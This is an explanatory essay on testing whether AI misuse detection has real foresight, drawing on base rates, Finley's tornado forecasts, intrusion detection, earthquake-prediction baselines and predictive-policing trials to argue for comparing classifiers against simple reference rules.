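# How to test whether AI misuse and threat detection has real foresight

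## Hits, false alarms and base rates

AI chatbot companies monitor their users' conversations for misuse. Software scans for signs of fraud, hacking, weapons development or planned violence, employees read some of what it flags, and the company may then close an account or call the police. Governments and researchers also draw up lists of people who might turn violent, or publish warnings about dangers that AI may soon create. People often credit such work with foresight, the ability to anticipate harmful events, and usually cite a list of successes as evidence. Claims to predict earthquakes rested on the same kind of evidence, and over several decades seismologists worked out how to test them.

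Suppose a company announces that its system correctly warned of 50 violent attacks last year. If the system issued 60 warnings in all, that is a remarkable record. But suppose it issued 500,000 warnings across 10 million accounts, and 1,000 of the account holders attacked someone. A random draw of 500,000 accounts would have contained 50 attackers on average, so the system did no better than chance. To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs the total number of warnings, the number of attacks the system missed and the number of people it watched. Such figures are often missing. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that it gave no number of users or of resulting arrests.

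### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a detection chain that begins with classifiers (models that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. These automated tools produce flags, which mark a message, conversation or account for attention. User reports feed into the same process, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*.

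Trained staff then read the flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review, or find a violation serious enough for a ban. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal it. A limited number of cases go to a deeper investigation that rates the risk on structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't named a target, a weapon or a date.

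The number of flags matters at every step because people have to read them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with millions of messages.

This chain mixes detection with prediction. Detection means deciding whether a message, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, breaks a rule. A competent reader can usually do that by looking at the message. Prediction means judging whether the person will hurt someone, which only later events can settle. OpenAI gives both questions to the same reviewers, who decide whether the activity violates policy "and/or" indicates that the user may carry out an act of violence. The answers can easily differ. A novelist who asks for a realistic death threat may break a rule and pose no danger, while someone planning an attack may ask only about opening hours.

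A company can judge content correctly without predicting anything. OpenAI flagged and banned the account of the suspect in a Canadian mass shooting about eight months before the killings but did not refer her to the police, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). A flag becomes an alarm in the seismological sense only when someone specifies a target event (the event it is meant to predict, such as an act of violence) and a time limit. Even a referral for "imminent" harm falls a little short of that, since OpenAI's published criterion doesn't include a number of days.

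### The two-by-two table

Once a target event and a time limit exist, every account falls into one of four cells.

| | Target event happens | No target event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Flagged** | hit (a) | false alarm (b) |
| **Not flagged** | miss (c) | correct rejection (d) |

Four rates follow from the counts:

- Recall is the share of target events that the system flagged: a / (a + c).
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flagged: b / (b + d).
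- Precision is the share of flags that were right: a / (a + b).
- The base rate is the share of the whole population in which the event happens: (a + c) / (a + b + c + d).

People often confuse recall, the share of attackers that a system flags, with precision, the share of flagged people who are attackers. A developer can measure recall and the false positive rate on a test set with any number of harmful examples, but precision also depends on how rare attackers are among real users.

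Bayes' rule, the standard theorem for reversing a conditional probability, connects these quantities. Call the base rate p, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Among N accounts, Np will be involved in a target event, and the system flags Npr of them. The other N(1 − p) are harmless, and it flags N(1 − p)f of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels:

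precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

If 10 of 1,000,000 accounts belong to people who will carry out an attack within a year, a classifier with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% will flag, on average, 9.9 of the 10 attackers and 9,999.9 of the 999,990 other people. About 10 of the roughly 10,000 flags are therefore correct, which is a precision of about 0.1%.

Most people guess a far higher figure. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* attributes this error, the base rate fallacy, to the weight people put on the details in front of them at the expense of how common the thing is in general. The same classifier gives very different results as the base rate changes:

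| Base rate | Precision at 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |

The top row shows what a developer would see on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. The bottom row shows the same classifier in the example above.

Better recall barely improves precision. If the classifier caught all ten attackers, precision would still be 0.1%. A tenfold cut in the false positive rate would raise it about tenfold, to 1%. For half of all flags to be right, pr must equal (1 − p)f. For a rare event, this means the false positive rate can be no higher than the base rate times the recall, which is roughly 1 in 100,000 here.

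The flags are still useful, because they raise the chance that an account belongs to an attacker from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. That gain is the reason for putting human review after the software. Scientific American makes a similar point about medicine. A patient with a rash and a fever belongs to a group in which the disease is already more common, so a positive test is more likely to be correct. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the attackers among the flagged accounts and wrongly pass on 1% of the rest. They would send about 9 attackers and 100 harmless people to the next stage, and precision would rise to 8%.

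That calculation is probably too optimistic. It assumes that the reviewers' errors are unrelated to the classifier's, but both judge the same conversation, so a joke or piece of fiction that fooled the classifier might also fool a tired reviewer. The reviewers would also have to read 10,000 cases to find those nine.

Scientific American reports that police face recognition software scanned about 170,000 faces at the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff and flagged 2,470 as possible matches for persons of interest. Of those matches, 2,297 were wrong. Precision was therefore 7%, even though the software wrongly flagged only about 1.4% of the crowd. Recall is unknown, because calculating it would require a count of the wanted people the cameras missed. This task was detection, which is easier than prediction because an officer could check a match on the spot by asking for a name,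 while a forecast that someone will commit a crime can't be checked immediately.

### Finley's tornadoes

Weather forecasters had the same problem in the 1880s, as *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes. In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, ran an experiment in tornado forecasting. Twice a day from March to May, he used weather maps to predict whether conditions in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States would favour tornadoes over the coming hours. He then published the percentage of his forecasts that were correct.

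Finley's pooled results cover 2,803 forecasts. He forecast a tornado 100 times, with 28 hits and 72 false alarms. He missed 23 tornadoes and correctly forecast none the other 2,680 times. In total, 2,708 of his forecasts, or 96.6%, were correct.

The geologist G. K. Gilbert replied within two months that the method contained a "serious fallacy". Finley had treated forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult, though tornadoes were very rare. Someone who forecast "no tornado" every time, without looking at a weather map, would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%, a better score than Finley's by his own measure.

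Gilbert proposed a score that gives no credit for the easy cases, the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. That left 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred. Gilbert also corrected for luck. Someone who made 100 tornado forecasts at random over 2,803 occasions, 51 of which had tornadoes, would expect 100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 1.8 hits. Gilbert subtracted this from both Finley's 28 hits and the 123 occasions, then divided the first result by the second: (28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) = 0.216. According to Murphy, Gilbert attributed the hits beyond those expected by luck to "skill in inference", which may be the first use of the word "skill" in this field.

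Forecasters now use the word for any improvement over a stated reference forecast, the simple rule that a system must beat. The general formula is:

skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who matches the reference gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. Murphy lists three common references: chance, climatology (the long-run average for the place and season) and persistence (the assumption that present conditions will continue). Earthquake prediction has a similar reference, the automatic alarm, which predicts another earthquake after each one.

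A forecaster's skill score can be positive or negative depending on the reference forecast, so a claim of skill means little unless it names the reference. Measured by the share of correct forecasts against the rule "never a tornado", Finley's skill is (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752), or −0.86. A random forecaster who predicted tornadoes as often as Finley did would get about 2,656 right. Against that reference, Finley's skill is (2,708 − 2,656) / (2,803 − 2,656), or about +0.36. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, likewise reports a 36% improvement over random chance.

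The period used to calculate the reference's base rate also matters. H. H. Clayton objected in 1889 that Gilbert had taken the frequency of tornadoes from the same months as the forecasts he was judging, instead of from earlier records. Murphy agrees, because a forecaster deserves some credit for recognising that this season will differ from the last.

Finley could predict tornadoes to some extent. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts, about 15 times the base rate of 1.8%. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have been more accurate overall, although it would have given no warnings. Gilbert's comparison discredits Finley's published accuracy figure but leaves open whether his warnings were useful.

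Later in 1884, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different score, recall minus the false positive rate. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the predictions and a random one the rest, then solved for the infallible forecaster's share, which was 0.523 for Finley. Comparing Finley with the imaginary attack classifier shows how much the measures can differ.

| | Finley's forecasts | Imaginary attack classifier |
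| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 1.8% | 0.001% |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 98.2% | 99.999% |
| Recall | 55% | 99% |
| False positive rate | 2.6% | 1% |
| Precision | 28% | 0.1% |
| Peirce's score | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Gilbert's score | 0.22 | 0.001 |

The classifier has higher recall and a lower false positive rate than the sergeant, but its precision is nearly 300 times lower. A company could truthfully publish either Peirce's score, which is close to perfect, or Gilbert's, which is close to zero. Peirce's is high because it measures how well a system separates two groups, regardless of the base rate. Gilbert's is low because false alarms far outnumber hits.

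Some of the nineteenth-century critics thought it was a mistake to look for one good number. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle derived the chance-corrected version of Finley's percentage in 1888 and then disowned it, arguing that removing chance from such mixed figures "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". The meteorologist Wladimir Köppen preferred to show the whole table of forecasts and outcomes. That is still the better way to report on a detection system, since readers can calculate whichever score they want from the four cells.

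The cells are hard to fill in accurately. Finley admitted that his network of more than 800 reporting stations was too thin to cover the districts, so some tornadoes probably went uncounted. The problem is worse for a company that watches for violent users. It knows whom it flagged, but it learns of a miss only if somebody later connects an attack to an account.

A warning can be wise even when precision is low. In 1890 Nichols, who wrote on the economic value of forecasts, argued that "the greater the importance the smaller need be the probability" that justifies a warning. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a massacre may well justify ten minutes of a reviewer's time, but it would be a poor reason to send armed police to someone's home. The precision a system needs therefore depends on what its operator does with a flag. Later steps, where mistakes harm the user most, need far higher precision than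 early ones.

### Why false positives set the limit

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) brought the argument closer to present-day misuse detection by applying Bayes' rule to software that looks for network break-ins. Its example is a hypothetical small site with a few dozen machines. Each day, the site writes 1,000,000 log records and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in 1,000,000 records, or 2 in 100,000.

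Axelsson first assumed that the detector had 100% recall. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. Lowering recall to a more realistic 70% reduced that share only to 58%. Raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 mattered much more. The site's one security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so only about 2% of alarms would be real. By then, Axelsson wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise an attack.

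Axelsson then compared published test results with his requirement. The anomaly detectors, which flag anything unusual, had false positive rates at least ten times too high. A few other systems came close, including the best signature-based detectors, which look for known attack patterns. But in the evaluation that covered the signature-based systems, recall fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. He also suspected that their false positive rates were low partly because the background traffic hardly changed between training and testing.

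He acknowledged that his inputs were guesses. Nobody had measured how often intrusions happened, and his view that operators lose faith once half of all alarms are false came from studies of power stations and factories. But his conclusion holds even if these guesses are quite inaccurate. If intrusions were ten times as common, the tolerable false positive rate would be ten times higher, but still only 1 in 10,000.

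Axelsson also asked what counts as one case, a question that applies directly to chatbots. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations and its errors are independent, a person who holds 100 harmless conversations a year has about a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. The yearly false positive rate per account is then about 1%, the same as in the example of the ten attackers. A false positive rate quoted per message or per conversation can therefore be a hundred times lower than the rate per user.

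A later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, starts from the dilemma that acting on every signal is costly but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative to both.

### Why earthquakes are a useful model

Tornadoes and network intrusions show how rarity affects a success rate, and earthquakes add two difficulties that matter for misuse detection. The first is that earthquakes cluster. A large one sets off aftershocks, so ground that has just shaken is much more likely than usual to shake again, and a forecaster can get hits merely by following recent events. Misuse may well cluster too, since people whom a company bans sometimes come back under new accounts. The second is that earthquake prediction has a long history of claimed successes. People have announced predictions based on radon gas, well water, electrical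 signals and animal behaviour, and have pointed to earthquakes that did follow. Because large earthquakes are rare and the stakes are high, a single apparent hit could win a method many supporters, so seismologists had to build tests strict enough to separate knowledge from luck. The comparison with misuse has a serious weakness, because an alarm does nothing to a geological fault, whereas a ban or a police visit may stop an attack, and afterwards nobody can be sure that there would have been one.

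## The simple rule a system must beat

J. P. Finley's tornado forecasts showed skill against a random forecaster but none against someone who always answered "no". Choosing a reference is harder for earthquakes because they come in bursts, so estimating how many hits luck alone would bring requires some theory of how earthquakes occur. Statisticians call such an assumption about luck a null hypothesis, and they reject it if a method gets far more hits than it predicts. Many researchers then conclude that the method works. Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, call this an error, because a null hypothesis can also be rejected because it describes earthquakes badly.

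### Five versions of luck

The simplest null hypothesis assumes that earthquakes are spread evenly over the study area and over time. Wyss and Burford used it in 1987 to assess their claim that they had predicted a magnitude 4.6 earthquake near Stone Canyon, California, about a year ahead, from an unusual lull in earthquakes on that stretch of the San Andreas fault. They put the probability of a chance success below 5%. Almost any forecaster would look skilled by this test, because most earthquakes happen on existing faults, and someone who knew only where the busiest fault was could beat the null hypothesis.

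A better null hypothesis gives each place its own long-term rate and keeps that rate constant over time. Kossobokov and colleagues chose this version in 1999, when they reported that their algorithms had anticipated four of the five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more around the Pacific between 1992 and 1997. They estimated the share of earthquakes, π, that would fall inside their alarms if past rates continued. They then calculated the chance that at least four of five independent earthquakes would do so:

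P = 5π⁴(1 − π) + π⁵

If π were 20%, P would be 0.7%. Kossobokov and colleagues reported a value below 1%. Under this null hypothesis, a forecaster gets no credit for predicting earthquakes on an active fault, but still gets credit for predicting them on one that has just moved.

A tester who shuffles the dates doesn't have to assume a rate. The tester keeps the place and magnitude of every earthquake in the catalogue (the list of recorded events) and randomly reassigns the recorded dates. Each place still has the same number of earthquakes. But a main shock and its aftershocks, which struck the same place within days, usually end up months or years apart, so the shuffled catalogue has almost no local clustering in time.

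Other researchers remove clusters from the real catalogue by deleting all smaller earthquakes within a set distance and number of days after each earthquake. They treat the rest as random in time. Luen and Stark find this implausible because the deletions leave a gap around each large event, so the remaining earthquakes are more evenly spaced than random ones would be. The outcome of a test also depends on the distance and number of days chosen, and nobody knows for certain which earthquakes are aftershocks.

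Finally, seismologists can build the clustering into the reference forecast. The standard choice is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS, which gives the expected rate of earthquakes at time t and place x as

λ(t, x) = μ + Σ g(t − tᵢ, |x − xᵢ|, mᵢ)

Here μ is a constant background rate, and the sum runs over every earlier earthquake i, with its time tᵢ, place xᵢ and magnitude mᵢ. Each one raises the expected rate by an amount that is larger for stronger earthquakes and fades with time and distance. Aftershocks are included in the sum, so they raise the rate too. Government agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted ETAS for operational forecasting (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024, *EarthquakeNPP*).

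ETAS comes in stronger and weaker versions. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) compared two on Chinese earthquakes from 2000 to 2023, and the one whose background rate varied by place forecast better than the one with a uniform rate. A new method could therefore beat the weaker version in China just by assigning higher rates to provinces that have more earthquakes.

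A reference forecast can also get the average rate right but the frequency of bursts wrong. Igilik (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, divided the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains of Central Asia into large cells and counted the earthquakes in each one every week. Over 144 test weeks, six of the 2,448 weekly counts reached three or more. ETAS with the usual Poisson distribution for counts, in which the variance equals the mean, predicted only 0.72 such counts. Adding one parameter for the spread of the counts raised the prediction to 4.45, which is statistically compatible with six. Six is a small number, but a later blind test on data from 2024 to September 2026 again rejected the Poisson forecasts. A method compared with such a reference could seem to foresee bursts only because the reference underestimates how likely they are.

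### A worthless rule that passes

To demonstrate the problem, Luen and Stark used a rule that requires no knowledge of geology. After every earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, anywhere in the world, it predicts another at least as large within 50 km and 21 days. They applied the rule to a global catalogue for 2000–2004, where it produced one alarm for each of the 2,013 earthquakes of that size.

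Large earthquakes nearly always have aftershocks, so the test also used a stricter definition of a hit. An earthquake counted only if no larger one had struck within 50 km in the previous 21 days, so the rule earned no credit for the smaller shocks that followed a main shock. It still scored 85 hits, about 4% of all the earthquakes.

Luen and Stark then tested the rule with a common significance test. They kept the 2,013 alarms fixed, shuffled the dates of the earthquakes 1,000 times and counted the hits in each shuffled catalogue. The highest count was 48. The P-value, which is the share of shuffles with at least as many hits as the real record, was below 0.001, so the worthless rule easily passed the usual standard of 0.05. It also passed with a higher magnitude threshold and with a single year of data.

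| Period and minimum magnitude | Earthquakes | Hits, aftershocks included | Hits, strict count | Most strict hits in 1,000 shuffles | P-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004, 5.5 | 445 | 95 | 30 | 28 | < 0.001 |
| 2004, 5.8 | 207 | 24 | 7 | 10 | 0.041 |
| 2000–2004, 5.5 | 2,013 | 320 | 85 | 48 | < 0.001 |
| 2000–2004, 5.8 | 996 | 114 | 29 | 19 | < 0.001 |

The rule passes because every alarm starts just after an earthquake, when another is most likely. Suppose an earthquake off Sumatra on 1 March sets off an alarm that lasts until 22 March. If a larger earthquake strikes there on 5 March, the alarm counts as a hit. In a shuffled catalogue, the alarm still covers the same three weeks off Sumatra, but the two earthquakes have random dates, perhaps in 2001 and 2003. The test is comparing the weeks after an earthquake with ordinary weeks at the same place. Passing it confirms that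 earthquakes cluster, which seismologists already knew.

Holding the alarms fixed makes no sense for a rule of this kind. If the Sumatran earthquakes had struck in 2001 and 2003, the rule would have issued its alarms in those years and none in March 2004. Most serious methods also use recent earthquakes as evidence, so their alarms would change too. Recalculating the alarms for every shuffle would remove that inconsistency, but the rule would probably still pass, because a shuffled catalogue has hardly any of the local clustering that the rule relies on.

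Taking area and time together, the three-week alarms covered at most 0.036% of the Earth's surface over the five-year period. If earthquakes were uniform in space and time, the rule would average fewer than one hit, and its 85 hits would look like a gain of more than a hundredfold. Measured against the best shuffle, the gain is less than twofold. There is no gain over the automatic alarm, because the rule is itself an automatic alarm.

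Luen and Stark's remedy is to keep the real earthquake record fixed, run a simple rule on it, and check whether the proposed method gets more hits than the rule does. They compare this to weather forecasting, where a meteorologist who can't beat "tomorrow will be like today" has little to offer. In 1996, Kagan judged the disputed VAN predictions of Greek earthquakes against an automatic alarm.

An automatic alarm may cover far more space and time than the method under test, and more coverage brings more hits. Stark therefore had the rule toss a biased coin after each earthquake and issue an alarm only on heads. The tester can set the bias to make the two sets of alarms equally large. Repeating the tosses also shows how often the simple rule would do as well as the method by luck. *A few considerations for ascribing statistical significance to earthquake predictions* (Stark, 1996) argues for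 this approach because it needs no probability model of earthquakes. The common assumption that main shocks follow a Poisson process can make chance predictions look significant or make sound predictions look insignificant.

### Who chooses the rule

Even with this remedy, someone still has to choose the simple rule, and there is no geological reason to use exactly 50 km or 21 days. A critic who already knows the record could adjust those numbers until the rule beat almost any method, and a developer could pick numbers that made the rule easy to beat. The rule therefore has to be set before the test, preferably by someone with no stake in the result.

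Developers usually choose the baseline their system must beat, and many choose badly. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examined 141 papers that used AI to forecast earthquakes. Only 66.9% compared their model with any baseline, and most of those baselines were other machine-learning models or a simple Poisson process. An elaborate model can easily match another one and still forecast worse than an aftershock formula.

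Stockman and colleagues tested five neural network models, whose developers had reported good results on earthquakes, against ETAS on Californian data. None did better than ETAS. An earlier benchmark for such models had left out ETAS and had a faulty test set. The test set excluded November 2010 to December 2011, a period that included the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake in Japan, because the benchmark's designers considered the earthquake sequences "too long" and treated them as outliers. The benchmark also alternated training and test periods, so a model could train on the weeks just after a test period, when aftershocks carry information about the earthquakes it was supposed to forecast.

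A reference can be too weak in less obvious ways. Igilik had previously reported that a neural network forecast Central Asian earthquakes better than a linear model, but only the network could learn a separate average for each map cell. Once Igilik gave the linear model a constant for each cell, the network's advantage on the error measure shrank to 3.4% and was not statistically significant (P = 0.57). That remaining advantage came entirely from one of 4,420 observations, each covering one cell in one week, and without it the network did 0.7% worse than the linear model.

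The most recent models have closed part of the gap. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhu, 2026) describes QuakeGen, which generates maps of likely aftershocks much as an image generator makes pictures. On earthquake sequences around the world, it beat the simpler Reasenberg–Jones model, which the US Geological Survey uses for its aftershock advisories. On daily forecasts for southern California, it matched well-tuned versions of ETAS. Both results are progress, since earlier neural models lost to ETAS on the same regional benchmark. But QuakeGen showed skill in the technical sense only relative to Reasenberg–Jones, not relative to well-tuned ETAS.

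A method must beat a good reference to support a claim of skill, but that may not make it worth using. Its extra hits may come from small events that nobody needs a warning about, or its lead may depend on one unusual week. A method that doesn't beat the reference can still be useful. For example, one that gets as many hits as the automatic alarm, but on different earthquakes, would add a great deal to it. The tester should therefore also check which events each one caught and how much the forecast improves when the new method is combined with the simple rule.

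### A network and a single neuron

In August 2018 *Nature* published *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, by DeVries, Viégas and colleagues, and announced in its news pages that AI "nails" aftershock prediction. The researchers divided the ground around each main shock into cubes 5 km across and trained a neural network to predict which cubes would contain aftershocks over the following year. The network's inputs were 12 numbers describing how the main shock had changed the stress in a cube, and its training data covered more than 131,000 pairs of main shocks and aftershocks.

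DeVries and colleagues scored the forecasts by AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen cube with aftershocks gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen cube without them. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.849 on earthquakes outside its training data. The change in Coulomb stress, a traditional measure of whether a fault has moved closer to slipping, scored 0.583.

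Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, reran the comparison with a logistic regression, which is equivalent to one artificial neuron. It had two parameters, compared with the original network's 13,451, and its only input was a single measure of stress. Its AUC was 0.85. When they replaced stress with the distance from the rupture and the average slip of the main shock, the model needed three parameters and its AUC was 0.86.

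*Forecasting aftershocks* (Mignan, 2019) explains that aftershocks are most common near the rupture and become rarer with distance, as seismologists had known for decades. A network that learns to predict more aftershocks close to the fault has learned most of what there is to learn from these data. Distance also explains why the network passed its significance test. DeVries and colleagues compared its forecasts with thousands of maps of randomly scattered aftershocks, and almost any map with higher risk near the fault would beat those.

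DeVries and colleagues reported AUCs of about 0.847 for two single measures of stress in one of their own figures. They presented the measures' resemblance to the network as a discovery about the physics that the network had helped them make. Mignan and Broccardo answered that the same research group had already ranked such measures in 2017 and obtained about 0.85 without deep learning. *Nature* published their critique, *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, in October 2019, with a reply from Brendan Meade, the original paper's senior author.

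The network predicted aftershocks much better than Coulomb stress did, but only as well as distance or slightly worse. Even the best of these models had a precision of only about 5% at the usual threshold, because few of the cubes contained an aftershock.

### Aftershock models in policing

Burglaries cluster too, because burglars often return to the same street. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, borrowed ETAS to predict crime in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. They divided each police district into boxes 150 metres across and gave box n a rate of crime at time t:

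λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The background rate μₙ reflects how much crime the box had over the past 365 days. Each crime at an earlier time tᵢ temporarily raises the rate, and ω sets how fast this increase fades. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off. For each shift, the model selected the 20 boxes with the highest rates.

The researchers mainly compared the system with professional crime analysts, who chose the same number of boxes. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day choosing them and relied mostly on where known offenders lived and worked, while the Los Angeles analysts looked mainly at maps of the past week's crimes. To keep patrols from affecting the score, the researchers ran silent tests, in which officers did not receive the predictions under evaluation. They later added two simple rules, one picking the boxes with the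 most crimes in the past three days and the other using the past seven. The table gives the share of crimes that fell inside the chosen boxes in the silent tests.

| Method | Maidstone, Kent | Sevenoaks, Kent | Southwest Los Angeles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random boxes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Three-day map | 2.9% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| Seven-day map | 6.2% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Crime analyst | 6.8% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
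| Aftershock model | 9.8% | 6.8% | 4.7% |

The model predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts. In Maidstone it predicted about 85 times as much as random boxes would have, though this larger figure is much less meaningful. A seven-day map did about as well as the analysts and required no analyst time.

The trials didn't compare the model with a map of the past year's crimes. The model had a year of data and the maps it was compared with had a week at most, so its lead may come mostly from the extra data rather than the aftershock formula. Its choices were stable, with 97% of its boxes in Southwest Los Angeles reappearing the next day and 62% still there after 30 days. Setting θ to zero in the equation would have produced a long-term map to compare it with. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier work in which statistical models beat long-term maps on historical data, but the field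 trials didn't test this. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, which sold such predictions to police forces, and three others sat on its advisory board.

In Los Angeles, where officers also patrolled the boxes, the researchers estimated that the model's predictions reduced crime by 7.4%. They found no statistically significant reduction for the analysts' boxes. But the difference between the two is too uncertain to establish that the model's boxes prevented more crime. The estimates were about 1.0 fewer crimes per 1,000 minutes of patrol for the model and 0.5 for the analysts. That is a difference of 0.5, with an uncertainty of about 0.7 based on the published standard errors.

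In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), the news organisation The Markup compared 23,631 predictions from PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, with crimes reported in Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Fewer than 100 matched. Plainfield was a good place for a test because officers said they had never used the software to direct patrols. The Markup also excluded the few predicted areas that police had happened to visit.

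The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that 32 of Geolitica's 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault were right, a precision of 0.6%. Because some predictions overlapped, those 32 matched only 20 of the 139 robberies and aggravated assaults. Geolitica's 10,141 burglary predictions matched 8 of 116 reported burglaries. Across all the crime types the software was meant to predict, its predictions matched 34 of 336 crimes, or 10%.

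These figures are compatible with the field trials, because The Markup's headline figure is precision and the trials reported recall. Plainfield's 10% recall is close to the 9.8% in Maidstone, the best result in the trials. Precision in the trials was also low. In the silent test in Southwest Los Angeles, 46 crimes fell inside the model's boxes. If the model placed its full 20 boxes on every shift, it chose 4,680 boxes, which is about one crime per hundred boxes. The places and crime types differ too much for a closer comparison, and the size of the watched area affects both precision and recall.

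Low precision alone can't show that Geolitica lacked skill, because robberies are rare in any one block during any one shift. The Markup judged the software slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map" but did not test a simple rule on the same days. Such a rule might have done well. In a Seattle study that The Markup cites, half of the reported crimes happened on 4.5% of the blocks. The Markup also quotes Ana Lalley, a police chief in Illinois, who wrote that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. The Markup has published its data and code, so anyone could rank Plainfield's blocks by crimes in the first few months and test that ranking on the rest of the year.

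Geolitica's website carried a testimonial from a Plainfield sergeant about a restaurant robbery ten feet from a predicted location. The department's captain said he wasn't familiar with the incident. Even if it happened as described, software that makes about 80 predictions a day will produce a few such matches by chance.

### Reference rules for AI misuse

A company that credits its misuse classifier with foresight could run the same kind of comparison. Four simple rules seem the most natural candidates.

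The closest equivalent of the automatic alarm is a rule that flags every account with an earlier violation. Suppose 10,000 of a company's 10 million accounts will break its rules next month, and 50,000 accounts broke them in the past year. If 4,000 of next month's violators are among those 50,000, the rule has a recall of 40% and a precision of 8%. A random draw of 50,000 accounts would catch about 50 violators. A classifier that flags 50,000 accounts and catches 4,200 violators would therefore catch 84 times as many as chance, but only 200 more than the rule.

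A developer could exploit this rule by giving the classifier each account's history and reporting all hits together. The remedy is to count first violations separately, much as Luen and Stark refused credit for smaller aftershocks. If most of the 4,200 were first-time violators, the classifier would be very valuable, because it would catch people whom the list misses. But some clustering would remain even among first violations. Banned users who return under new accounts look like first offenders, and when a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) circulates online, many unconnected people may try it in the same week. A system could get a run of hits on new accounts by flagging anything similar to yesterday's confirmed misuse, which is useful detection but requires no insight into who is dangerous.

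Keyword matching is the simple baseline for misuse detection, as distance from the fault was for aftershocks. The rule flags any conversation that contains a word from a fixed list, such as the name of a nerve agent or "ransomware". OpenAI already uses blocklists in its detection chain, so a company may already have this baseline. A classifier that relied on such words would flag both a historian who asks about the Tokyo sarin attack and a person who wants to repeat it. It would still score well on any test set in which the harmful examples contain the alarming words and the harmless ones are about recipes and homework. A fair test would include harmless conversations full of such words and harmful ones without them. A logistic regression on word counts would be a somewhat stronger baseline, and a large language model that only matches it has learned little beyond vocabulary.

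Some systems also predict the kind of harm, and for these the simple rule to beat is always guessing the most common category. If 70% of confirmed cases are fraud, a system that labels every case "fraud" gets 70% of the labels right. Public warnings can be right in the same way. Someone who predicts every year that criminals will use AI for scams will be right every year. Reporting results for each category, along with its share of cases, would reveal this kind of guessing, because a system that always answers "fraud" identifies no other kind of case.

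Forecasts of how much misuse will occur should be compared with last period's rate. If a company confirmed 1,000 cases last quarter, the rule predicts 1,000 this quarter, adjusted for any change in the number of users and in how many cases the staff can review. Without this comparison, a forecaster could predict "continued attempts" and claim success when they continue. If cases have risen by about 10% a quarter for two years, the rule should include that growth, or a forecaster could get credit for extending the trend. The rule also needs a realistic spread. As with Igilik's busy weeks, a Poisson distribution around last quarter's rate could make an ordinary burst of misuse look almost impossible, and anyone who had vaguely warned of a surge would seem to have foreseen it.

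A serious test would put all this information into one small model and give it the same number of flags as the classifier. Outsiders can't build that model alone, because only the company has the account histories and the confirmed cases. The company could let an outside tester choose the rule in advance, run it on the company's records, and publish which violators each method caught.

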